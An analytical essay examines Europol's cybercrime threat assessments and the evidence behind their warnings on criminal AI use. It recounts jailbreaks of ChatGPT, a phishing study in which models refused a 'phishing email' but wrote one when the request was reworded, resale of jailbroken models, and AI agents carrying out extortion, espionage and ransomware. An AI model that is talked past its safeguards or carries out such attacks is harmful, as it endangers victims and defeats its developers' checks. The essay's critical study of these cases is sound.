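# Europol's Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment and its warnings on criminal use of AI

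## What the assessment is and how Europol makes it

The Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) is a public report on cybercrime in the European Union. Europol, the EU's police agency, has published it almost every year since 2014. Since 2023 it has included warnings about generative AI, which produces text, images, sound, video or code on request. Europol warns that criminals use generative AI to break into computers, defraud people and make child sexual abuse material.

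Europol, which is based in The Hague, pools intelligence from national police forces, analyses it and helps them run investigations that cross borders. The national forces make the arrests. Europol's European Cybercrime Centre (EC3), which opened in 2013, does this work for online crime and writes the IOCTA.

EC3 wrote the first edition, Europol's *The Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (iOCTA) 2014* (2014), for "decision makers at strategic, policy and tactical levels", which roughly means ministries, EU officials and police chiefs. The assessment's most concrete use is in EMPACT, a programme through which EU countries agree which kinds of organised crime their police will tackle together. Europol's *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) 2020* (2020) said the assessment would help set the 2021 plans for three priorities: attacks on information systems, child sexual abuse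 and payment fraud. The IOCTA contains few precise percentages, but these matter less to a police chief deciding where to put investigators than knowing what is turning up in cases and what may turn up next.

Europol also publishes a broader assessment every four years, the EU-SOCTA, which covers all serious and organised crime and last appeared in March 2025. The IOCTA overlaps heavily with it. Ten of the 49 endnotes in Europol's *Steal, deal and repeat* (2025), that year's IOCTA, cite the EU-SOCTA. A warning about AI that appears in both documents is therefore best counted once.

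### How many editions there have been

Europol's *Threat assessment (Abridged)* (2011), a forerunner of the IOCTA, dealt with "internet facilitated organised crime" and was meant to help plan a European cybercrime centre. That centre, EC3, produced the first edition under the present name in 2014.

The EU criminal law journal eucrim has numbered later editions inconsistently. In *IOCTA 2024*, Riehle (2024) called that year's edition the tenth. A year later eucrim also called the 2025 edition the tenth, and in *IOCTA 2026*, Riehle (2026) called the edition of 28 April 2026 the eleventh.

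Europol's *Threat assessment on internet facilitated organised crime* (2018) was the fifth edition in five years, and the agency announced *IOCTA 2023* (2023) as the ninth. Only three editions therefore appeared in the four years from 2019 to 2022. Europol described the 2023 edition as covering the previous 24 months, so the year without an edition was almost certainly 2022. The 2024 edition was the tenth, the 2025 edition the eleventh and the 2026 edition the twelfth.

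ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Europol published no IOCTA that year, so the first edition to deal with modern chatbots had to cover two years of change.

### Where the material comes from

Until 2019 Europol sent every member state and several other countries a survey on each main area of cybercrime. Respondents mostly picked answers from a drop-down menu. For the 2020 edition Europol switched to open-question interviews with national police, its own experts and EC3's three advisory groups, whose members come from internet security, finance and telecommunications. The team conceded that the answers became "less comparable in a traditional sense", but saw this as a chance to show how complex cybercrime is.

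By 2025 the assessment relied more on Europol's own material. Europol listed that edition's sources as cases EC3 had supported, interviews with its own operational experts, input from the advisory groups and other Europol analysis, supplemented by open sources. The "core dataset" for Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) is criminal intelligence from major investigations that the agency supported in 2025. EC3's specialists add their knowledge, and the team assesses everything against indicators covering who the criminals are, how they work, what infrastructure they use, how money moves and what harm results. Europol describes the data as primarily qualitative and the resulting view as "law enforcement centric".

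These changes make editions hard to compare. When Europol wrote in 2026 that something was "on the rise", it was not repeating a measurement from 2019.

The endnotes give a rough idea of the assessment's other sources. In the 2025 edition, eleven of the 49 cite security companies such as CrowdStrike and Trend Micro, which know a lot about attacks but also sell protection against them. Another ten cite "Europol information", which outsiders cannot look up. That is understandable, since police cannot publish files from live investigations. The sourcing is thinnest on criminal use of AI. The 2025 edition's short discussion of AI abuse has three endnotes, which cite Trend Micro, the news site Bleeping Computer and an academic paper. In the 2026 edition, the section on automation and AI has a single endnote, to Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Europol may well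 have based many of the other sentences on cases, but readers usually can't tell which ones.

### What case files can and cannot show

Casework provides strong evidence that a practice exists. For example, in October 2025 police from several countries arrested seven Latvians who ran a "SIM farm", racks of devices that let fraudsters send messages and open accounts using other people's phone numbers. According to Europol, the network had at least 1,200 devices and 40,000 SIM cards, and its customers had created more than 49 million online accounts.

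It is much harder to tell how common a crime is or whether it is growing. A crime reaches Europol's files only if a victim notices and reports it, a national force investigates, and the case is big enough or international enough for Europol to get involved. Cases drop out unevenly at each of these steps. In 2014 Europol admitted to "a lack of reliable figures" in the same sentence that described considerable increases in cybercrime. In 2020 it said that reporting problems prevented an accurate picture of prevalence across the EU. It noted that ransomware victims are reluctant to come forward, and that better reporting might explain part of an apparent rise in phishing (messages that pretend to come from a trusted sender).

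The 2026 edition has an example of the distortion that arises because known cases partly reflect where police are looking. Europol calls the Philippines a hotspot for live-streamed child abuse that people in the EU pay to watch. It adds that the country's prominence is most likely related in part to the good police cooperation already in place there, and that many victims live in other regions where the crime goes under-detected.

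Europol's 2025 edition covers only the parts of the criminal ecosystem "visible to EC3", because much of the trade in stolen data happens in closed channels.

AI creates two further difficulties. Investigators often cannot tell whether a machine wrote a message. Even when they know that one did, the harm AI added is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose a gang uses a chatbot to write a thousand emails and twenty people pay. Perhaps fifteen would have paid if the gang had written the emails in its own clumsy prose, or perhaps two, but the case file records only the twenty who did pay.

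Advertisements are even weaker evidence. Two large criminal forums, Cracked and Nulled, offered AI-based tools to scan for security holes before police closed the forums in January 2025. These offers prove that such tools were for sale, but not that they worked or that many people bought them. Europol warns that sellers of stolen data often exaggerate, and that some of their goods are fake or years old. Sellers of criminal AI are probably no more honest.

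### What Europol said about AI before 2023

The first IOCTA, in 2014, mentioned AI only briefly. Europol listed it with wearable devices, cloud computing and other technologies that would give criminals new ways to attack.

The following year's edition had a whole appendix on the subject, Europol's *An outlook into criminal offences related to artificial intelligence* (2015), and it reads strangely now. Its main example is a self-driving car on a narrow road with concrete bollards on both sides. A child jumps out, and the car must either hit the child or swerve and perhaps kill its passenger. The appendix then raises four legal problems:

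- Who is liable: the hardware maker, the software company or whoever put the system into use?
- When does failing to restrict what a machine can do become a crime of omission?
- Can a machine have *mens rea*, the guilty mind that criminal law normally requires?
- What would the penalty be, given that prison is no use?

Europol thought AI might be a "game changer" but found it difficult to say whether it was more of a challenge or an opportunity for the police. This appendix discusses AI as a possible offender or a target for hackers, but not as a tool for writing convincing fake letters from a bank.

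By 2020 the main report was paying less attention to AI. That edition's key findings do not mention it, and Europol concluded from its interviews that cybercrime is "an evolution, not a revolution".

Europol had moved its thinking about AI into other reports. Also in 2020, it published *Malicious Uses and Abuses of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what criminals were doing with AI and what they might do next, with Trend Micro and UNICRI, the United Nations institute for research on crime and justice. In 2022 it published *Facing reality?*, a report on deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered sound, images or video that imitate a real person. Both reports came out before ChatGPT and were largely about what might happen in the future.

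### How a figure gets into a report

*Facing reality?* is widely quoted for its forecast that up to 90% of online content might be synthetic by 2026. Europol attributed the forecast to experts, and its own casework could not have produced such a figure. It is also unclear whether the 90% is a share of web pages, videos, hours of viewing or something else, and these shares could differ widely. In one of the few attempts to measure anything close, the marketing firm Graphite ran an AI detector over a large sample of English-language web articles in 2025 and classed about half of the new ones as AI-written. That share is well below 90%, and it excludes everything that people had already put online. People have repeated the forecast as Europol's own, which gives it more authority than any guess about the whole internet deserves.

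The 2025 IOCTA reports that people click on phishing messages written by large language models (the AI behind chatbots) significantly more often than on those "likely written by humans". This smaller example is easier to trace because an endnote gives the rates as about 54% and 12% and cites a 2024 experiment by Fredrik Heiding and colleagues.

The experiment and both figures are real, but the 12% came from a control group that received generic phishing emails. Heiding's team also had human experts write personalised emails, and these had the same 54% rate as the fully automated ones. With 101 participants spread over four groups, none of these rates is very precise. The study found that a machine can match a skilled human at this task, which is not what Europol's readers learned. That finding is still worrying, because the machine is much cheaper.

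### The case for more police access to data

Criticism of Europol's threat assessments predates its AI warnings. In 2007 the criminologist Petrus van Duyne reviewed the agency's first assessment of organised crime under the title "the unfulfilled promise", objecting largely to its method. Another objection is that the IOCTA is also advocacy. In her foreword to the 2026 edition, Europol's executive director, Catherine De Bolle, calls it "a critical call to action", and in the introduction Europol urges police to invest in AI and to argue for stronger data retention and lawful access. An agency that wants new powers has some reason to describe threats vividly. This doesn't make its warnings false, but it is a good reason to look for evidence from people with no stake in the matter.

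The requests have little to do with AI and are long-standing. Europol's *The Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) 2015* (2015) already had an appendix on "the encryption debate". Europol set out its current argument in 2025. End-to-end encryption means that only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so the company that carries it cannot provide its contents, even under a warrant. Investigators must then use metadata, such as subscriber details and logs of internet addresses, to work out who is in contact with whom. But EU countries have different rules on how long providers must keep these records, and providers often delete them before investigators in another country can request them.

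Europol therefore wants common EU standards for keeping and handing over metadata, within the limits set by the EU's Court of Justice, which allow this only for serious crime and only when it is necessary and proportionate. It also wants "lawful access by design" to encrypted channels. In 2026 Europol added that providers should have the same policies on which data they keep, as well as on how long they keep it.

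The first request seems reasonable to me, measured against ordinary police needs, and courts at least know how to weigh the loss of privacy. The second has a technical problem, since experts have repeatedly called such access impossible, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol Says Criminal Demand for Data is "Skyrocketing"* noted. The usual reason is that anyone who finds or steals the police's means of access can use it too. On the related idea of scanning messages for illegal material, Ranger's *Euro police chiefs rekindle end-to-end encryption battle amid continued rollouts* quoted the Open Rights Group, a British campaign group, as saying that no available technology makes scanning compatible with strong encryption. European police chiefs reject the choice between privacy and public safety as too binary, as heise online's *Europol warns industry and governments about end-to-end encryption*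 reported, and want companies to build systems that allow them to comply with warrants. In the 2025 edition, Europol does not explain how such a system would work.

The IOCTA has become part of the political argument over encryption, and the European Commission cites the 2025 edition in its own case. On 24 June 2025, the same month that edition came out, the Commission published a roadmap that includes new data retention rules and support for tools to access encrypted data, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission publishes its plan to enable more effective law enforcement access*. Computer Weekly's *Europol seeks evidence of encryption on crime enforcement as it steps up* reported that Europol has also asked member states for examples of investigations that encryption has frustrated. A collection of examples will not show how often encryption defeats an investigation, or how often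 the police get around it.

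## The 2023 ChatGPT report and the warning about hacking by beginners

Europol first warned about modern chatbots in *ChatGPT* (2023), a short report separate from the IOCTA. The agency published it on 27 March 2023, four months after OpenAI released the chatbot. The report's boldest claim was that people with no technical knowledge could now attack other people's computers. Europol has repeated versions of that claim since.

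### What the experts did

Europol's Innovation Lab, which studies how new technology may change crime and policing, held workshops for the agency's specialists in organised crime, cybercrime, terrorism and other fields. They tested criminal uses of ChatGPT and looked at how it might help investigators. ChatGPT ran on the GPT-3.5 model at the time. When OpenAI released GPT-4, which it described as less likely to answer harmful requests, the lab rechecked the criminal uses its experts had found. All of them still worked, and some of the harmful answers were more advanced.

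ChatGPT had safeguards against such requests, but Europol found that users could get round many of them "fairly easily". It added that OpenAI had blocked one famous jailbreak (an input that makes a model answer requests its safeguards should refuse), and that no working version was available when Europol wrote its report.

Police received a longer version of the report, which Europol did not release. The public version leaves out nearly everything a reader would need to judge the exercise, including how many requests the experts made, how many ChatGPT refused and how many of the answers were correct. "Still worked" could mean that a request succeeded on the first attempt or the thirtieth.

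A bigger problem is that Europol did not compare ChatGPT with any other tool, even though it conceded that all the information the chatbot provided was "freely available on the internet". It argued that a chatbot is more convenient than a search engine because it gives specific steps and answers follow-up questions instead of returning a pile of pages. This is plausible, but Europol also warned that ChatGPT's answers were often basic, and often wrong while sounding right, and beginners are the least able to spot the mistakes. Europol did not test which effect matters more, which could be done by setting the same task for some beginners with a chatbot and others with only a search engine. But it called the report a "first exploration", and a few workshops are enough to show police officers what a new tool can do.

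### What Europol claimed and advised

Leaving aside phishing, which belongs with fraud, Europol made three claims that need different evidence:

- Chatbots speed up learning about crime. Someone who knows nothing about a subject, from burglary to terrorism, can quickly pick up the essentials.
- People without technical skill can make basic attack tools, such as fake web pages that collect passwords.
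- "Dark LLMs", which later editions call malicious LLMs, "may become a key criminal business model of the future". These are language models that someone has built, altered or sold for crime.

Europol's evidence for the claim about attack tools was weak. Europol wrote that malicious actors had quickly used ChatGPT to create malware, but the December 2022 blog post it cited, by the security company Check Point, was a demonstration by Check Point's own researchers. They know what to ask for and can tell whether the resulting code works, so their success doesn't show much about what beginners could do.

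The report's five recommendations were milder than its warnings. Europol wanted police to raise awareness so that companies would close loopholes, to study the effects on every type of crime, and to work with the technology industry on safeguards. It also wanted officers to learn to use chatbots and check their output, and suggested that forces might train models on their own data, provided they respected fundamental rights.

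### From forecast to established fact

A year after the forecast about malicious LLMs, Europol's *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) 2024* (2024) reported that they were "becoming prominent tools" in crime-as-a-service, the sale or rental of criminal tools and services to other criminals. Europol said that services on the dark web could already help fraudsters write scripts and phishing emails. It also said, without singling out AI, that the number of cybercriminals was growing steadily, partly because new technologies lower the barriers to entry.

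In the introduction to its 2026 assessment, Europol wrote that more accessible AI tools lower the barrier to entry for cybercriminals, and that the dark web "remains an important hub" for malicious LLMs. Europol treats the second claim as settled but gives no figures on how many such models exist, who buys them or how much money they make. The fraud chapter, however, cites "industry intelligence" that criminals frequently rely on public models that they have jailbroken. Both claims can be true, since many malicious models could be on sale with few buyers, but criminals who can get what they need from an ordinary chatbot have little reason to pay for a special one.

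The 2026 edition is also inconsistent on agentic AI, which plans and carries out a series of actions with little human direction. The fraud chapter describes it as still "a developing driver for crime", but the outlook says, without citing a case, that criminals "have already begun" using agents that can run entire criminal workflows "with little to no human involvement".

### The market for malicious models

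The best evidence on malicious LLMs comes from the places where people sell them. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) used the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They collected 97,895 AI-related threads that began between November 2022 and December 2025, and later extended the sample to July 2026. Two researchers analysed about 3,200 of the original threads closely, and one of them read more than 20,000 other discussions.

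The researchers found many advertisements for "Dark AI" up to late 2024, but few signs of satisfied customers. In most of the discussion, people asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking or complained that the code did not work. WormGPT, the product newspapers covered most eagerly, never had as many as 25 threads about it at one time. The self-described developers of one much-reported product, which the researchers do not name, withdrew it and admitted that it was only an unrestricted chatbot. They said anyone could get the same results or better by jailbreaking ChatGPT.

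Interest in this market has declined since early 2024, so the 2024 IOCTA, which covers 2023, probably describes it near its peak. Two years later, the phrase "remains an important hub" seems too strong.

Some of the products worked. Hughes and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Lin and others examined 212 services that sold access to jailbroken models. The researchers were able to get basic malicious code and phishing pages from them. All 212 services depended on eight back-end services. Almost no criminals can train a leading model, so most of these sellers resell access to other companies' models, and their product gets worse when those companies improve their safeguards.

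AI companies seem to have improved their safeguards. Since late 2024, forum users have complained that jailbreaks are hard to find and stop working within days or a week. Some have moved to open models that they run on their own computers, where nobody can patch a jailbreak, but these models were slower and less capable. The Cambridge team found "compelling evidence" that safeguards help, and noted that this was perhaps an odd finding for a critical paper.

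This is consistent with what Europol found in 2023. An expert in a workshop needs a jailbreak to work only once, so a safeguard that fails now and then won't stop them, but it can still ruin a criminal business that depends on the jailbreak every day.

### What beginners get out of AI

Evidence from the same forums so far gives little support to the claim that AI turns beginners into hackers. Hughes and colleagues found that chatbots mostly save time for people who can already program. These people use chatbots much as they used search engines and cheat sheets before, often to write legitimate software. Beginners struggle because they can't tell which part of the code is broken or what to ask for. When one user showed off a method for hiding malware made with a chatbot's help, another replied that defenders would be delighted to face such opponents.

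From January 2026, many forum members took up Anthropic's Claude models for coding, as legitimate programmers did. Newcomers continued to complain. The researchers found no credible account of anyone on the forums using AI to discover a new security hole.

Their explanation is that coding was never the main obstacle. Ready-made attack scripts are easy to find, and the harder parts of the business are attracting customers, moving money and avoiding detection. Europol's own material supports this. Ransomware locks a victim's files until a payment is made, and Europol says public ransomware programmes allow "almost anyone" to sign up and attack. The programme's owners supply the software and take a cut. Access to the latest version of LockBit, once the world's biggest ransomware operation, costs a little over €400. A beginner who can rent professional software for that price has little need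 to write a worse version with a chatbot.

The forums are also relevant to the claim about learning, at least for hacking. Newcomers come for company and status as well as knowledge, and a chatbot provides only knowledge. Evidence from hacking forums cannot show whether chatbots have taught anyone burglary or terrorism.

The study may miss successful criminals who keep quiet. Its forums are open to anyone, so they reveal little about closed groups. The researchers reply that if AI were producing large gains, somebody would be selling guides and tools based on it. That is a good argument about products advertised as AI, but a weaker one about AI-written malware that the seller presents as ordinary, since neither a buyer nor a researcher could easily tell the difference.

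Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes one such seller, based in the UK, who had been selling ransomware on dark web forums since at least January 2025 for between $400 and $1,200. The malware was capable, but Anthropic concluded from the seller's requests to Claude that this person seemed unable to program the encryption or fix faults without Claude's help.

This case most closely matches Europol's 2023 prediction, but Anthropic inferred the seller's ability from the requests, and someone who asks a machine to do everything may be lazy rather than unskilled. Anthropic also didn't give the number of buyers or victims.

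Anthropic has better evidence from a different scheme that AI can substitute for skill. The company found North Korean operatives who apparently could not write basic code or professional English on their own, yet held programming jobs at Western technology companies and satisfied their employers with Claude's help. If AI can help such people do full-time engineering jobs, it can probably give a novice hacker at least some help.

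Prosecutions of beginners are rare, but in October 2024 a Tokyo court gave a suspended sentence to a 25-year-old man with no background in IT who had used chatbots to create malware meant for extortion. The police reported no damage from it.

### Six hundred firewalls and a lot of failures

A case from early 2026 shows more precisely how far AI helps an attacker. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal, or possibly a small group, who broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. Amazon's investigators rated the attacker's skill as low to medium. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan the work and write the tools, and produced as much software as one would expect from a well-funded team.

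The break-ins were simple. The attacker looked for devices left exposed to the internet with weak passwords and no second login step. In several organisations, the attacker then copied the complete database of staff credentials and targeted the backup servers, as criminals often do before releasing ransomware.

But the attacker failed at nearly everything harder than this. The AI's plans were technically accurate, but when a network did not match the plan, the attacker could not adapt, repair a failed attack or think of another approach. The attacker usually moved on to an easier victim. AWS concluded that the attacker's advantage lay in "efficiency and scale, not in deeper technical skill".

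Europol's warning was about people with no technical knowledge, and this attacker had some. That distinction is little comfort to the owners of the 600 devices, because a mediocre hacker who can try thousands of devices is a real threat to anyone whose device is poorly secured. Strong passwords, a second login step and keeping control panels off the public internet are old and fairly cheap defences.

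The investigators learned so much because the attacker left plans, tools and victims' data unencrypted on a public server. Careless criminals are easier to study, so published cases probably understate what a competent person can do with the same tools.

### Attacks that AI agents carried out

Europol could have supported its 2026 statement about autonomous crime with a case that was already public. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its tool for writing and running programs, in an extortion campaign that in about a month affected at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

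Claude searched for vulnerable systems, collected passwords and helped the criminal move through the victims' networks. It then extracted and sorted their data, examined their finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The criminal threatened to publish the data instead of locking the victims' files. The demands ran from $75,000 to more than $500,000. Anthropic did not report how many victims paid.

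Anthropic gave no percentage for Claude's share of the work. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. But the criminal had given Claude written instructions on how to attack and which targets to prefer, which a beginner could hardly have done. Klein described the case as one sophisticated person doing the work of a team.

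Three months later, Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently, according to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Only some of the break-in attempts succeeded, as The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) noted. The percentage doesn't measure how important the remaining 10 to 20% of the work was, and it comes from a campaign by state spies, who are far from beginners.

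The case closest to Europol's "little to no human involvement" came in July 2026, after the IOCTA was published. Sysdig, a cloud security company, described an operation called JadePuffer. *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* (Constantin, 2026) reported it as the first ransomware attack that an AI agent had planned and carried out without human direction. The agent broke into a server through a known flaw, stole credentials, moved to a second machine, encrypted more than 1,300 configuration records and wrote its own ransom note. When a login failed, it fixed the problem in 31 seconds.

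Within days, Michael Clark of Sysdig clarified that a person had chosen the victim, set up the servers and supplied credentials for the victim's database, which had been obtained in an earlier break-in. *Перша автономна атака ШІ програми-вимагача потребувала контролю людини* (Сизов, 2026) gives Clark's account in Ukrainian. The agent did all the technical work of the attack, which is remarkable, but it did not run the whole criminal operation.

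Europol was right to say in April 2026 that criminals had begun to hand large parts of an attack to AI agents, but the phrase "little to no human involvement" was too strong for the cases documented in detail so far.

Hughes and colleagues warn that accounts like these are far from objective, because security firms have good reason to present small experiments as a major trend. They also mention a rebuttal of the spying report that suggests a high failure rate. An AI company's motives are more mixed, because a story about its product being used to rob hospitals is bad publicity, even if it also advertises the product's abilities. Like Europol's own casework, these cases show that such attacks happen, but not how often.

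### New criminals, or busier old ones

*Unintentional Consequences* (2025) instead looked at totals, testing whether cybercrime rose after the public release of generative AI. It found increases in reports of malicious internet addresses and of cryptocurrency scams. These increases are suggestive, but ChatGPT came out in the same month that the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, which could have changed both the number of scams and people's willingness to report them. Even a real increase could have come from existing offenders working faster rather than from new ones.

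Other expert assessments have mostly favoured the second explanation. OpenAI said in October 2024 that it had seen no meaningful breakthrough in hackers' ability to create new malware with its models, and Google reported in January 2025 that hackers using Gemini were becoming more productive without gaining new capabilities. In May 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved.

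Those judgements are now old by the standards of AI. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) cited tests in which models' hacking abilities had doubled in six months. A model's abilities in tests are a poor guide to how criminals use it, since criminals have to find it, get past its safeguards and make money from it. But those abilities set the upper limit on what criminals can do with it, and they are growing quickly.

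Evidence up to mid-2026 suggests that AI has mainly helped people with some skill work faster and attack more victims at once. The beginners with no technical knowledge whom Europol described in 2023 appear in a few case files, usually without any known victims. The forum study is the strongest reason to think that such people are still uncommon, because it covers thousands of would-be hackers who had a strong incentive to boast if AI had worked for them.

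The best argument on the other side comes from what the human did in JadePuffer. Choosing a victim requires no programming. Criminals can rent servers, and Europol describes specialised dark web markets that sell stolen credentials. If an agent can reliably do the rest, the human mostly has to buy or rent what the attack needs, which a beginner can do.

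## The warning about fraud and phishing

Fraud needs even less programming than hacking. A fraudster mostly has to write convincingly to strangers, and writing is what chatbots do best. Europol's warning about fraud was therefore more plausible from the start than its warning about beginner hackers.

### From better grammar to voice bots

In its 2023 report on ChatGPT, Europol pointed out that obvious spelling and grammar mistakes used to give away many phishing emails. With a chatbot, someone with only a basic grasp of English could pose convincingly as a bank or a manager, and do so faster and on a much larger scale. The agency also expected criminals to generate fake social media activity to make bogus investments look popular.

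The 2024 IOCTA added a warning about cloned voices. Europol said fraudsters were using them in CEO fraud, where criminals pose as the boss and order a payment, and in "shock calls", which typically claim that a relative is in trouble and needs money at once. Shock calls surged in 2023, with thousands a day and hundreds of thousands of targets across the EU. In describing the surge, Europol mentions faked caller numbers, social engineering and call centres but not AI, so it is unclear how many of the calls used cloned voices. The same edition reported that AI-generated advertisements were luring people into investment fraud.

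Europol's *European Union Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment* (March 2025) added warnings about scam messages in many languages and live video deepfakes, and noted that such tools require no specific technical skills. The 2025 IOCTA, published in June, listed more effective social engineering among its key findings. Europol's only figures for this came from the phishing experiment by Heiding and colleagues.

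By 2026 Europol was reporting that AI writes scripts for call-centre staff, and that voice bots screen potential victims "at industrial volume" before a human fraudster takes over. It cited no specific cases and did not say how many calls were made. It also predicted that agentic AI would raise the threat from online fraud to "unprecedented levels".

These statements show, at most, that fraudsters use AI. They could use it every day without earning more. Judging the warning requires knowing whether AI messages fool more people, whether they cost less, and whether victims have lost more money as a result.

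### Experiments on real people

For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people through flyers and emails at universities. The participants gave their university and field of study, and expected to receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers instead sent each participant one of four kinds of phishing email, chosen at random, and recorded who clicked the link.

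Their AI tool searched the web for each person, usually reading two to five sources, and wrote a profile of the person's work, interests and colleagues. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote an email tailored to that profile. Most models refused to write a "phishing email", but complied when the researchers asked for an "email" instead.

As the first section explained, 54% of recipients clicked on the fully automated emails, the same rate as for emails written by human experts, compared with 12% for generic spam. The rate was 56% when a human could correct the AI's work. Each group had about 25 people, so these rates represent about three clicks on the spam and 13 or 14 on each of the other types of email.

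The AI's tie with the experts is less impressive than it sounds, because the AI researched each person individually while the experts sent everyone in their group the same email, an invitation to join interdisciplinary research projects. But it is unusually easy to find one email that suits everyone at a university, and the researchers doubted that the experts' email would work on a more varied audience. A fairer test would have both sides tailor messages to the same individuals. *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), a pilot study with 25 targets, noted that there was little evidence of this kind.

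AI had improved quickly, though. In an earlier experiment with 112 participants, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding and others, 2023), 30 to 44% of recipients clicked on emails written by GPT, compared with 69 to 79% for emails that humans had designed using a set of persuasion rules. Another 2024 study, described in the review *Network Intrusion Detection* (2025), found that AI emails posing as internal company messages worked as well as those written by communications professionals. All these experiments used models that are now well out of date, so their results probably understate what a criminal can do today.

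Newer phishing studies have mostly asked people for their opinions instead of recording their clicks. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants gave AI emails an average score of 4.17 for realism, while another group gave 3.77 to examples from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. Personalisation seemed to matter, since it was weak in seven of the ten most suspicious AI emails but in only two of the ten least suspicious. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) tested four levels of workplace detail by asking people whether they would open the link. It described earlier findings on AI's persuasiveness as mixed and noted that a wrong detail can expose a scam. People rating emails in a survey are looking for tricks, which they may not be doing at work.

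The best evidence that AI can beat humans comes from a study of romance scams, in which a fraudster spends weeks or months winning someone's trust before asking for money. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), people chatted for seven days without knowing that some of their partners were AI agents. They trusted the AI more, and 46% did a task when the AI asked, compared with 18% when a human asked. Doing a task in a study is a much smaller step than sending a stranger one's savings, but romance scams depend on winning trust first.

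### What a click costs

AI could be valuable to criminals even if it only matches human experts, provided it is cheaper. Heiding and colleagues published enough figures to work out the cost of a successful click. For each AI email, they counted one minute of human time, four cents for running the models and one cent for the web domains needed to get past spam filters. The minute costs nine cents at the average Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, so each email costs about 14 cents. Since 53.8% of people click, a click costs about 26 cents.

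For an expert's email they counted 30 minutes, which gives $5.06 per click, or 19 times as much. But this is unfair to the expert, because it charges the full half hour for every recipient when one email served the whole group. Sharing the writing time among 25 people changes the answer:

| Kind of email | Share who clicked | Cost per click, full writing time charged for each recipient | Cost per click, writing time shared by 25 recipients |
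|---|---|---|---|
| Generic spam | 11.5% | $11.98 | $0.56 |
| Human expert | 54.2% | $5.06 | $0.22 |
| AI | 53.8% | $0.26 | Each email is different |

On this basis the expert is slightly cheaper than the AI, but at the American wage the researchers used, $34.55 an hour, the AI costs $1.16 per click and the expert $1.29.

AI saves criminals a lot of money when they want a different email for every target. When the researchers did the tool's work by hand for four people, each one took about 34 minutes. AI saves much less when every target can get the same email, such as a fake parcel notice. Europol's claim that AI makes deception cheaper is right for personalised fraud, but it matters less for the crude mass mailings that fill most spam folders.

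The study's headline estimate, that AI makes phishing up to 50 times as profitable, is less reliable. It assumes that each successful fraud brings in $136. Nobody had a credible figure for how many clicks lead to a payment, so the researchers used rates of 0.6 to 7.9% from legitimate marketing. They also left out the time it takes to turn a click into money. They put the cost of building the tool at $16,120, so a criminal would have to target between 2,859 and 54,123 people to break even, which a gang could easily do.

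### Scam centres

The economics are different for romance scams. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* describes an industry that depends on trafficked or coerced workers, who live in guarded compounds and handle dozens of conversations at once. These gangs spend little on wages, so they have less to gain from automation than an ordinary call centre would. But automation could still reduce their spending on buildings and guards, as well as the risk that workers escape and talk to the police.

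AI companies have mostly caught scammers using chatbots as assistants. In early 2025, OpenAI banned accounts that used ChatGPT to translate and write messages for a romance scam, apparently run from a compound in Cambodia. Anthropic's August 2025 report described a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users that offered Claude's help in writing emotionally intelligent messages to romance scam victims. In both cases, people still ran the scam. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as criminals used it to commit them.

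In its outlook for online fraud, Europol expects an "autonomous digital workforce" to replace the people who now do the labour. The technology is probably ready, since Heiding's tool could already run a phishing campaign from research to sending in 2024, and the romance agent maintained its persona for a week. If Europol is right, scam compounds should start to need fewer workers, but the 2026 edition gives no example of one that does.

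### Whether victims have lost more

Fraud losses are rising, but official figures provide little information about AI's share. The best attempt to measure it comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports from victims and counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its report on 2025. It received 22,364 such complaints, with losses of $893 million, according to PPC Land. The centre received 1,008,597 complaints in total, with losses of $20.877 billion, so AI-related complaints made up about 2% of complaints and 4% of losses.

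Total losses grew by 26%, or roughly $4.3 billion. AI-related losses would account for only about a fifth of that increase, even if all of them were new in 2025 and none would have happened without AI.

The FBI's count is rough because it covers complaints that, in the words of PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, "contained references" to AI. The figure is probably too low, since victims often cannot tell that a machine wrote to them, and SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) called it "a floor, not a ceiling". But it can also include scams that did not use AI. Someone who put money into a fake "AI trading" scheme may mention AI because it was the bait, even if humans wrote every message.

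Most of the AI-related losses, $632 million, came from investment scams, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. That is only 7% of the $8.6 billion that victims reported losing to all investment scams.

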